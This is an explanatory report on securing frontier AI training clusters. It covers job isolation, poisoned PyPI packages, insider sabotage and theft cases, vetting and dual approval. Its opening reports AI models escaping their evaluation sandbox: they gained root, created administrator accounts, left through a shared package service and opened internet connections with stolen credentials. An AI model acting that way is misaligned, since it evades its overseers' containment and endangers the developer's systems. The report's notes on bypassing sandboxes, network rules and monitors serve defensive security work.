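In its first measures, on 20 July, OpenAI blocked the evaluation, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and required every job in the environment to run in a small virtual machine. At first it denied these jobs all outbound network access. It also began to rebuild the compromised cluster from scratch, which is sensible because an intruder who has had administrator control may have left a way back in.

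OpenAI then set out a more permanent design, based on the assumption that an attacker may take over a job, a service or a whole host. High-risk or untrusted code must now run inside a virtual machine. This puts a hypervisor between code that exploits a kernel flaw and the other jobs on the host. The rule should make an escape like the one in *NVIDIAScape* much less useful, provided the flawed software runs inside the virtual machine rather than on the host.

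The sandbox and the cluster's infrastructure separately restrict these jobs' network access. An attacker who breaks out of the sandbox may be able to switch off its network rules, but the cluster's rules should still apply. High-risk jobs are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly through another system, except through a controlled cache that some of them need.

Indirect routes out of a cluster are easy to miss. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns that blocking outbound internet access can leave other ways out. Its example is ChatGPT's code sandbox, which blocked ordinary web requests but allowed another kind of traffic that could carry data out. OpenAI fixed this in February 2026. Such a channel is far too slow for model weights but could carry a decryption key.

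OpenAI removed the package service from this environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk jobs can reach. Removing the package service addresses what went wrong in July more directly than the other changes do, because it closes the route that the models took. The drawback is that jobs must get their packages another way, such as from an image built and checked beforehand.

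The design also tries to stop jobs and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. During the incident, the models used stolen credentials to create new connections between OpenAI's infrastructure and the internet. Independent firewalls and gateways now enforce these boundaries, and further controls stop jobs from opening new outbound paths.

Some invented numbers show why this matters as much as having two layers. Suppose that each network layer has a 0.10 chance of failing against a particular attacker. If the failures are independent, both fail with a chance of 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. Now suppose that the attacker also has a 0.05 chance of stealing a credential that can switch off both layers. The total becomes:

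0.05 + (0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.06

The stolen credential now accounts for most of the risk, and a third layer under the same administrator would hardly change the total. Putting the two layers under different administrators would help more, as would making the boundaries impossible to change from inside the cluster.

OpenAI went further in October, when it described offline environments for training and evaluating frontier models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November statement, training jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of giving the order. That is a big improvement on the five and a half hours on 19 July, but the 35 seconds don't include the time before somebody decides to act.

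OpenAI also restricted access to weights, mainly to contain the model that had caused the incident. It moved that model family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began to change the encryption keys. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every job that used the family. Six days later it shut down one more checkpoint, which had been receiving little traffic. A developer that can overlook a running copy of a model during a major incident may well overlook idle copies in ordinary times, and storage rules protect only the copies that someone knows about.

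These remedies do not fully cover compromised experiments. The strictest rules apply to high-risk jobs and untrusted code, which includes model-written code and software that a model's output might compromise. An altered training script, or a malicious package that it installs, would run without those rules if OpenAI had classed the job as ordinary. Large training experiments also use the network fabric, which OpenAI's technical report does not mention, so the sandbox rules can't simply be applied to every job on a cluster.

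### Did isolation fail, or was there too little of it?

There is a decent case that isolation failed. The models found previously unknown flaws, and after OpenAI repaired the shared service, the models found another way through it within days. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, who took part in the outside investigation, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that models will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if they still have the same motives. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) also concludes that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

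Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, reports that security experts drew the opposite lesson and want the most capable models tested in fully separate environments, perhaps with no outside network connection. On this view, the isolation was too weak because OpenAI had blocked jobs from accessing the internet directly but left them able to reach a service that could access it for them.

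The incident mostly supports the call for more isolation. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked a model's attempt to reach the internet directly, even though the model already had root on the virtual machine around its sandbox. The model got out through the shared service instead. Many jobs used one credential for that service, which also weakened the identity layer. The developer had left these openings for convenience and could close them.

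More isolation can delay research. OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A developer that wanted every experiment to run offline in a virtual machine would have to either accept some of that delay permanently or apply the strictest rules only to the jobs that most need them.

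Cotra's objection is strongest when the intruder is the developer's own model. She proposes training models to have no tendency to cheat, which would remove the motive behind the July incident. That training would not stop a criminal group that has put hostile code into an experiment, perhaps with the help of another company's model. The developer still needs containment against that attacker. The July incident suggests spending first on removing shared services and on giving staff the authority to stop a suspicious job quickly, because a stronger container alone would have left the models' way out open.

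## Does job isolation protect against malicious third-party software?

A training job runs a lot of code from outside the company, including frameworks such as PyTorch and the many smaller packages they depend on. Much of it comes from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish packages. Downloaded models are another source of outside code. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists adapters, tokenizers (which cut text into pieces for a model) and loading scripts among the components that attackers can tamper with. It adds that a model repository can include code that runs as soon as someone loads the model.

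When a job's owner installs a poisoned package, it runs with all of the job's rights and doesn't have to break in. The first job to install a malicious version of a popular package could be the one that holds the frontier weights, rather than a minor experiment.

A malicious package can run its code even if the owner never uses the package. Python reads files ending in .pth every time it starts and runs some of the lines in them. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular tool for sending requests to different companies' models. One of them contained such a file, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), so starting any Python program in the same environment would have set off the malware. LiteLLM is also often installed as a dependency of other software, such as an agent framework, so a researcher could easily install it without knowing.

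### In a small experiment

Suppose a malicious package sends the attacker every credential and file it can reach. If it runs in an experiment with narrow access and no weights, isolation can confine it like any other hostile code, so the developer loses one dataset and some research code but no checkpoint.

Credentials are the bigger worry because the attacker can use them outside the job. A stolen SSH key, which logs its holder in to servers, works from any machine that can reach those servers, however well the developer isolated the job it came from. Isolation therefore confines the package only if the job holds no credentials that work elsewhere.

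That can be hard to arrange in a cloud. Attackers poisoned LiteLLM again in October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that this malware also requested the credentials of the machine's role from the cloud provider's metadata service. Those credentials belong to the host, so giving each job a separate account does not protect them if the job's container can still reach that service.

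### In the job that holds the weights

Isolation between jobs does not stop a malicious package from reading frontier weights when it runs inside a training or inference job that loads them. The job must be able to read the checkpoint, so the package can too. The package can also read the weights from memory, since it runs in the same process. A stronger sandbox around the job does not prevent this, because the package and the weights are both inside it.

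*(A)iSpy* (2026) bases its threat model on this kind of attacker, who publishes a malicious extension for PyTorch or another runtime (the software that executes a model). Runtimes let outside packages help optimise and run the model. The extension runs without system-level privileges, which helps it avoid detection. A monitoring tool that looks for container escapes would probably miss it, because it stays inside its container.

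The developer can still limit what leaves the job and which code may run beside the weights. For one terabyte of weights, RAND's cap of 1 percent a year allows 10 gigabytes a year, or about 320 bytes a second if spread evenly. At that rate, copying all the weights would take a century, but a 10-kilobyte file of keys would get out in about half a minute. With a looser cap of one megabyte a second, all the weights could leave in under 12 days, and a large training run can last much longer. So the cap has to be very tight, and the job should hold few credentials worth stealing.

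### In a build system, base image or mirror

Many jobs use the same base image, a ready-made file system for containers that a shared build system produces. Others install packages from an internal mirror of PyPI. If the malicious package gets into the image, the build system or the mirror, it can enter many jobs at once. Isolating the jobs from each other doesn't prevent this, because the developer's own systems deliver the package to each one. The models in OpenAI's July incident got out through the package mirror, and an attacker could also use it to get in.

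If malware runs on both sides of a boundary, the attacker can steal the weights without lateral movement. One copy writes the weights to a shared directory, and another copy, in an experiment with internet access, sends them out.

In the March compromise, the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that 40 to 50 percent of installs fetched the newest version. If a cluster started 2,000 jobs a day, evenly around the clock, and each job installed LiteLLM, about 210 would have started in that window and about 95 of those would have picked up the malware.

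An infected base image could do more damage. If the build system had made a new image during those two and a half hours, every job that used it afterwards would have carried the malware until somebody noticed and rebuilt the image. A company's mirror of PyPI can also keep serving a bad version after PyPI has withdrawn it from its own servers.

### Compromises from 2022 to 2026

The best-known early case involved PyTorch's nightly build, a test version released daily. PyTorch kept a package called torchtriton on its own index, and somebody registered the same name on PyPI. The installer gave PyPI priority, so it downloaded the fake package. According to PyTorch (2022), the malware took environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them out inside DNS queries, the lookups that turn names into network addresses. A network may allow these queries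 even when it blocks web traffic. The malware skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more, so it could not have taken a frontier checkpoint. According to Wiz (2022), the person behind the package denied malicious intent and said the data was gone.

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack on LiteLLM back to 19 March 2026, when attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build pipeline. The attackers used credentials from one victim's build system to attack the next. After Trivy, they compromised packages on npm, the JavaScript equivalent of PyPI, and another scanner, KICS. On 24 March they used a stolen token to publish the two malicious versions of LiteLLM, and three days later they did the same with Telnyx, another Python package.

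LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes is probably more accurate, since PyPI ran the servers and timed each step from upload to quarantine.

The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and Kubernetes tokens. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* also lists secrets from build systems and cryptocurrency wallets. Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (August 2026) reported that malicious LiteLLM releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

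Job isolation could have stopped one part of the March attack. The malware also spread to Kubernetes clusters, according to *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) by FutureSearch, the company that first alerted PyPI. It could not have done so from a job whose Kubernetes account was unable to start anything outside the job, but it could still have sent out that job's own credentials.

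The October attack on LiteLLM was more sophisticated. In May someone at the company had accidentally published a master key, and the company noticed but never revoked it. Jensen and Wang (2026) describe what followed in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On 10 October the attacker used the key to obtain a token with owner rights over all of LiteLLM's code repositories, then collected two engineers' tokens. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but that week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve one. On 21 October the attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another, and LiteLLM's official pipeline built, signed and published the malware.

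This time the container images were infected too, including those tagged "latest" and "main-stable". A developer that built its own base image from either one while it was infected would have passed the malware on to every job that used that base image. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could access. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

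Similar attacks have occurred on model repositories. In May 2026 attackers copied the description of a small OpenAI model to a fake repository on Hugging Face and added a loading script that fetched malware from elsewhere. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter on Hugging Face* (Martinez, 2026) reports that the fake topped the site's trending list within 18 hours. The malware ran on Windows, so it would have failed on the Linux hosts that most clusters use, but the same kind of loading script would work there with Linux malware.

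| Compromise | Time available | Downloads | What it took | Would job isolation have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, December 2022 | 25 to 30 December | No count from PyTorch | SSH keys, environment variables, small files | Partly, if jobs had not mounted home directories |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000, by PyPI's count | Credentials | Partly; it could have stopped the spread through Kubernetes |
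| Fake OpenAI model, May 2026 | At least 18 hours | About 244,000, probably inflated by bots | Browser data, access tokens, wallets | No, because the victims were Windows PCs |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI; 2 hours 40 minutes for images | About 49,000, by Wiz's count | Credentials, including those of cloud machines | Partly, if jobs had held only narrow credentials |

Download counts overstate the number of victims, since automated systems install the same package again and again.

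In another case, on 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of them from the AI developer Mistral, according to LiteLLM. In November they hijacked Microsoft's Agent Framework package. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that the malware ran every time Python started and searched for secrets from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and from GitHub's build system. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, also describes it as malware for stealing logins.

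None of these attackers is known to have taken frontier weights, but that is only mildly reassuring, because they were mostly collecting whatever credentials they could use or sell. Someone who wanted weights could deliver a different program in the same way, or use the stolen credentials to look for checkpoints. Job isolation would be much more useful against the use of stolen credentials, provided they came from a job with few rights.

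### Drivers, firmware and the isolation software

The GPU driver usually runs in the host's kernel. Firmware runs on the accelerators, the network cards and the small management computer that many servers contain. Software such as the hypervisor and the subnet manager enforces the boundaries between jobs. All of this is third-party code too, and a malicious version of any of it would already be running beneath the isolation.

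A malicious driver in the host's kernel could read the memory of every job on that host. Operators can reduce this risk by running the driver inside each job's virtual machine, where it can harm only that job. But the frontier training job also needs a driver and probably uses the same one. Dedicated hosts have the same weakness, since the operator normally installs one driver version across the cluster.

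None of the compromises above involved a driver or firmware. Far fewer people can publish an NVIDIA driver than a Python package, and operators update drivers less often, so this kind of attack is probably much rarer. It would also be much worse, since even an accidental flaw that Wiz found in NVIDIA's container software gave a container root on the host. The Trivy case also shows that attackers compromise security tools, which often have access to many secrets.

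A developer can install new drivers and firmware on experiment hosts some weeks before installing them on frontier hosts. This would expose malware that acts straight away, though a patient attacker could delay its activation. Job isolation helps protect the weights during this trial period because it leaves the experiment hosts with no route to them.

### Pinned versions and waiting periods

A developer can pin its dependencies with a lock file, which lists each package's exact version and a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. The installer then rejects any package that doesn't match. Pinning protected LiteLLM's official container image from the attack in March. PyPI warns that the popular command pip freeze does not produce a lock file, because it records versions without hashes.

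Pinning only delays the problem if researchers update to the newest version whenever they refresh the lock file. PyPI therefore also recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing a new release. That would have prevented both LiteLLM infections, since PyPI or LiteLLM withdrew the bad versions within hours. Three days might not have been long enough for torchtriton, which was available for about five days. Waiting also relies on other people to install the package first and notice that something is wrong.

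Waiting is risky when the new version fixes a security flaw. LiteLLM (2026) warns that attackers with AI agents can use a public patch to work out an exploit before users have upgraded, and now plans to give some users early access to fixes for the most serious flaws through a private registry. A developer that delays every update by three days would leave known flaws open for those three days. PyPI's answer is to scan for vulnerable packages and let urgent fixes skip the wait, but then somebody has to check those fixes quickly.

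### Signed builds

In March the attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's build pipeline. A check on where the release came from could have caught this. LiteLLM then adopted Trusted Publishers, PyPI's system of short-lived publishing credentials, which also lets users see whether a release came from the project's usual pipeline. Such a check would not have helped in October, because the malware came from the usual pipeline.

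A signature proves who built a package but not that its contents are safe. Reproducible builds provide a stronger check, because a second party can build the package from the public source code and compare the results. In October the attacker pointed the pipeline at a different repository, so an independent build would probably not have matched. However, checking every package this way takes computing time and engineers' attention, and some GPU software is slow to build.

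*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that signatures, lock files and container checks rarely cover the templates and configuration files that people download with a model. An attacker can alter these files without changing the model's weights. A developer would have to hash them too and review any code that comes with the model.

### Separate mirrors for experiments and frontier jobs

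Separate package mirrors are the most direct defense against malware that enters many jobs at once. Experiments could use a mirror with a wide choice of packages, while jobs that hold weights use one with a short, reviewed list. Each group also needs its own build system and base images, because an infected build would otherwise still reach both. The reviewed mirror must not automatically copy new packages from the other.

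The October attack offers some evidence that separate supply routes help. LiteLLM says the attack did not affect customers running the private enterprise release. Those customers still depended on the same company, though, so a more thorough attacker might have reached them too.

Reviewing third-party packages slows researchers more when they often need new ones. An experiment may try several packages in a week, and reviewing each one would be a real nuisance. A frontier training run uses a fairly stable set, so the same rule would delay fewer people. Moving an idea from an experiment to the frontier run can still cause delays, because a package that worked in the experiment may not be available in the frontier run. The developer would have to review that package at some point, and it is better to do so before the code runs beside the weights.

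## Does job isolation stop malicious insiders?

An insider already has an account from the company, so they don't need to break in or smuggle a poisoned package onto the cluster. How well job isolation can stop them depends on what that account allows. People with access to a developer's cluster fall roughly into four classes: researchers who may not read the frontier weights, researchers who may, administrators of hosts or storage, and administrators of the control plane.

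### Four classes of insider

| Insider | What isolation prevents | What it only records | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher without access to the weights | Opening frontier checkpoints; reaching the hosts of frontier jobs | Failed attempts to do either | Research code and data they may read; shared code that frontier jobs also run |
| Researcher with access to the weights | Reading other projects' weights; passing weights to a job with internet access | Each checkpoint they load | Copying or altering the weights inside their own jobs |
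| Administrator of hosts or storage | Reaching hosts and file stores that other people administer | Logins and administrative commands | The memory of jobs on their hosts; unencrypted files in their stores |
| Administrator of the control plane | Almost nothing | Changes to network boundaries, identities and job assignments | Everything that isolation is supposed to protect |

The records are useful only if the logs go somewhere the insider can't edit them.

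Isolation works best against researchers who don't have access to the weights. If one of them writes hostile code, it meets the same boundaries as code an outsider has planted in an experiment. Employees do have some advantages over outsiders, since they know where the checkpoints are and which colleagues are careless with file permissions. They can also change code that the whole company uses. If a researcher adds a few lines to a data-loading library and the frontier run imports it, those lines run beside the weights, just as a malicious package would. Job isolation won't stop this, though a colleague who reviews the change might catch it.

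Researchers with access load checkpoints as part of their normal work, so a log entry for a theft can look like any other. Isolation can stop a malicious researcher from sending a copy out through somebody else's job. If the researcher's own job has a route out of the cluster, the developer has to rely on an egress limit.

An administrator with root on a host can read the memory of any job running there. Fabric boundaries may still hold if someone else controls the equipment that enforces them, such as a switch or a DPU. An encrypted checkpoint is no use to a storage administrator if other people manage the keys. A developer can also appoint separate administrators for experiment hosts and frontier hosts. The experiment-host administrators would then have little more access to frontier weights than a researcher in the first class.

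Administrators of the control plane can go round all of this, because the cluster accepts their changes to identities and partitions as legitimate instructions.

### Sabotage at ByteDance and in Beijing

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with the training of AI models. *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (Xu, 2024) reports the company's allegation that the intern, who worked on commercial products and technology, tampered with code in June and July to disrupt training jobs because he was frustrated with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a Beijing court agreed on 25 November 2024 to hear the case. According to TechNode, the intern, surnamed Tian, repeatedly denied involvement.

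*The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* (Rogelberg, 2024) describes much more dramatic posts on Chinese social media about malicious code in a large group of GPUs and damage of up to $10 million. ByteDance said that reports of 8,000 GPUs and losses in the tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated, and that its large models were unaffected. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the damage, but the posts offered no better evidence.

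If ByteDance's account is right, Tian interfered with a research project inside his own team, so boundaries between teams would not have stopped him. Isolating individual jobs might have, if it had kept him from changing the code or files of his colleagues' jobs.

The facts of the Beijing case are better established because two courts have ruled on it. An engineer surnamed Wang worked in a technology company's AI short-drama department and also used the company's computing power for private jobs. 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026) reports that in September 2024 he ran a deletion command to free up space, and over 17 hours it erased 89 terabytes of models and training data. Wang said it was an accident. 北京新闻's *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026) reports that prosecutors used his phone messages and other evidence to show that he had long done private work on company machines and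 had deleted the data deliberately.

The trial court convicted Wang of damaging a computer information system. It sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay the company about 204,000 yuan, a little under $30,000. A higher court rejected his appeal on 26 June 2026.

Wang crossed a boundary inside the company. The data belonged to its AI games department, according to 星島日報's *AI算法工程師為私用算力 刪除公司89TB遊戲數據遭判刑* (2026). It is less clear how he got access. DoNews' *北京首例破坏AI模型案宣判* reports that he logged in without permission to a cluster the company no longer used, but the article is weak evidence because it is a machine-written summary that also calls the deletion accidental.

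Storage rules that kept Wang from changing the games department's files would have prevented the damage however he logged in. Old clusters are easy to leave out of such rules, and forgotten checkpoints tend to be stored on them. The command evidently ran for 17 hours without anyone stopping it. In that time, a thief could copy a terabyte at about 16 megabytes a second, which is slow for a cluster.

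### How the files left Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole documents rather than weights, using his work laptop. He wrote software that helped GPUs run machine-learning work, and Google had authorised him to see confidential material about its data centres. According to the original indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he copied text from Google's documents into the Notes application on his company MacBook, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He uploaded more than 500 files this way between May 2022 and May 2023.

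Google already limited the documents to staff whose work related to them, but that included Ding. It also logged file transfers from employees' machines. Moving the material through Notes helped him avoid immediate detection, and Google did not notice any of his uploads until December 2023, when he sent another batch to a second account. The Wire China reports that an investigator then questioned him by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted the files, and closed the case. Three weeks later, Google learned that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It searched his earlier activity only after that, and found the other uploads 19 months after they began.

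On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists designs for chips, cluster software and a network card among the secrets, but no model weights. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company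 sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Job isolation would not have stopped Ding, because he didn't need to enter any job. But his method would not have worked for frontier weights. The Wire China reports that he uploaded more than 14,000 pages. Even at a generous megabyte per page, that is about 14 gigabytes, and one terabyte of weights is about 70 times as large.

It is more worrying that Google missed the theft for a year and a half, even though it had logged what it needed to catch the thief. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft. A developer that relies on logs to deter researchers with access should expect similar delays unless somebody regularly checks the logs.

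The ByteDance and Beijing cases involved sabotage, and the Google case involved theft. Only Wang clearly went from his own area into someone else's, and no report suggests that any of the three used the fabric or broke out of a container. Three cases are too few to show how an insider would steal weights, especially as companies may never discover or disclose the more skilful thefts. But they suggest that insiders use the access they already have when it is enough.

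### Internal access at OpenAI

Former OpenAI staff say the company gave its employees a great deal of access. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said the company stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and the messaging service Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

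OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the weights. The company and one of the five sources also said it has restricted access to sensitive work. One source said that in August the executive in charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

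These accounts are partly compatible. A company can protect its weights fairly well while letting thousands of people read its research code. The former employees' complaints date back to before ChatGPT's release in 2022, so they are a poor guide to OpenAI's current controls. Still, broad access to code makes it easier for an insider to find weak points around the weights, such as a service with too many permissions. Outsiders can read the same code through stolen employee accounts. Plumb's *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (2026) describes how the security start-up Hacktron did this.

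There is also some evidence that managers put speed ahead of security. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives months before the July incident. The executives told them that tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to keep model releases on time. That dispute was about testing models, not insiders, but the same pressure would make it hard to take access away from researchers who find it convenient.

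In October 2026, US federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing that AsiaOne cites, he also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him. A court has ordered him to stay in custody, Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports, but has not convicted him. If the charge is true, he is another insider who wanted something other than weights and did not need the cluster to get it.

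### Vetting and monitoring

Isolation does little about people with legitimate access, so the developer also has to decide whom to trust with that access. The most detailed public proposal comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach RAND's security level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on the position's access to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure. Ordinary corporate staff are at level 1, and the custodians of the weights are at level 5.

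Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At levels 4 and 5, the developer also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. From level 3, staff must report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs, and from level 4 they must also give notice of travel.

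Some of these rules seem to address cases like Ding's. He hid his ties to two Chinese companies from Google, but he might have broken the rules too. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance so that he appeared to be in the office. Rules that rely on employees to report their own conduct need some independent check.

Monitoring under the draft also becomes stricter at higher levels. At levels 1 and 2 it consists of periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, while at level 5 the developer closely watches how staff use the protected systems. According to the US government guidance that the draft builds on, disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often come before some kinds of insider crime. ByteDance's account of a frustrated intern fits this pattern, but most frustrated employees never sabotage anything. The guidance also warns that using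 personnel records to look for these signs raises privacy concerns.

A warning system can flag many more harmless employees than malicious ones. Suppose one of 1,000 employees is malicious, and the system flags 90 percent of malicious employees and 5 percent of harmless ones. It would flag about 50 harmless employees and probably the malicious one. Investigating them all thoroughly would be expensive, and unpleasant for those investigated. Among 100 employees, the same system would flag only about five harmless ones, which is one reason to limit how many people have access to the weights.

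Thiergart and colleagues doubt that any of this is enough against the strongest states. They describe private vetting as inherently limited and leave open whether level 5 requires help from government, for example through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Their doubt seems justified, because a company can check only sources the law lets it use, and a clean record does not show whether a foreign service will later bribe an employee or threaten their family. Vetting is probably more useful against the criminals and disgruntled employees in RAND's class 3.

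### Approval by two people

Dual authorization reduces the damage when vetting fails, because a dishonest employee can't complete a sensitive action alone. Under the draft, a weight custodian at level 5 must be one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights. The developer can enforce the rule with software that requires both approvals, or by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person can use it without the other.

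Suppose that a developer has 20 custodians and that each has a 1 percent chance of being dishonest, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is dishonest is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

With dual authorization, a theft needs at least two dishonest custodians, and the chance of that is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ − (20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹) ≈ 0.02

With 200 custodians instead of 20, the two figures would be 0.87 and 0.60, so the rule loses much of its value when many people can approve. The calculation also assumes that custodians are dishonest independently, but a state that has recruited one custodian has a reason to look for a second. The guidance behind the draft suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

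Approvers also have to understand what they are approving. If they routinely accept colleagues' requests, one dishonest employee can get around the approval requirement. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker satisfied a two-engineer rule with two stolen tokens, so approvers also need to prove they are present, for instance by touching a device.

A training job reads the weights constantly, so nobody can approve each read. Two people can approve the job before it starts, but a researcher who can then run new code inside it can bypass their approval. The draft's weight enclaves prevent this by running only code that the developer has tested and signed. Requiring two people's approval is easier for rarer actions, such as exporting a checkpoint, changing who may read it or giving a job a new identity. Control plane administrators can do the last two, and job isolation does almost nothing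 to restrain these administrators.

The guidance warns against dual authorization where it would delay an urgent response. A developer could let one person immediately stop a job or revoke a credential, but require two people to grant access or copy weights.

### Staff who need the cluster but not the weights

Job isolation helps most if malicious insiders come from the staff more or less at random, because it keeps the frontier weights from the many people on a research cluster who never need them. But a foreign intelligence service can choose whom to recruit, and it can pick someone whose work requires access to the weights.

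Suppose a cluster has 1,000 users, of whom 900 don't need the weights and 100 have access to them or administer the systems around them. Without isolation, a malicious insider among the 900 has a 20% chance of stealing the weights, and isolation cuts this to 2%. An insider among the 100 has a 50% chance, which isolation does not change. Strict vetting, monitoring and dual authorization for the 100 would reduce it to 10%. A state recruits from whichever group gives it the better chance and, for simplicity, always finds someone willing.

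| Measures | Chance of theft by a random insider | Chance of theft by an insider a state has chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Job isolation only | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Strict controls on the 100 only | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The argument is right about a random insider, against whom isolation does more than strict controls on the 100. Against a state, isolation alone achieves nothing in this example because the state recruits one of the 100 anyway. But once the developer has strict controls on the 100, a state would do better to recruit one of the 900 if jobs weren't isolated, so adding isolation halves the remaining risk.

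If Thiergart and colleagues are right to doubt private vetting, the controls might lower the chance for the 100 only to 0.40. The state would keep recruiting from that group, so isolating the other 900 would again make no difference to the state.

The 900 must also lack access to the weights in practice. Many researchers who think they need the weights need only the model's answers, which an internal service can supply without giving them the file. Moving those people out of the smaller group makes isolation useful against them and leaves fewer people to vet. They lose some freedom to modify the model or study its internals, so researchers who do that work will have to stay among the 100.

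## Can outside evaluators share the hardware without endangering the weights?

Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes want to modify a model or study its internals, just as the developer's own researchers do. But the developer didn't hire them and may know little about their security. Unlike employees, they also want to keep their tests secret from the company that runs the cluster.

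### What a public interface leaves out

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also fine-tune the model on their own data and see some of its internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can read and change all of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer.

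Evaluators want this deeper access because prompts alone can miss dangerous abilities. Safety filters on a public model may hide what it can do, and a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may agree after fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box tests have been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular input.

A public interface doesn't give evaluators access to unreleased models. The forum post *Model access for third parties* estimates that public models will probably lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought.

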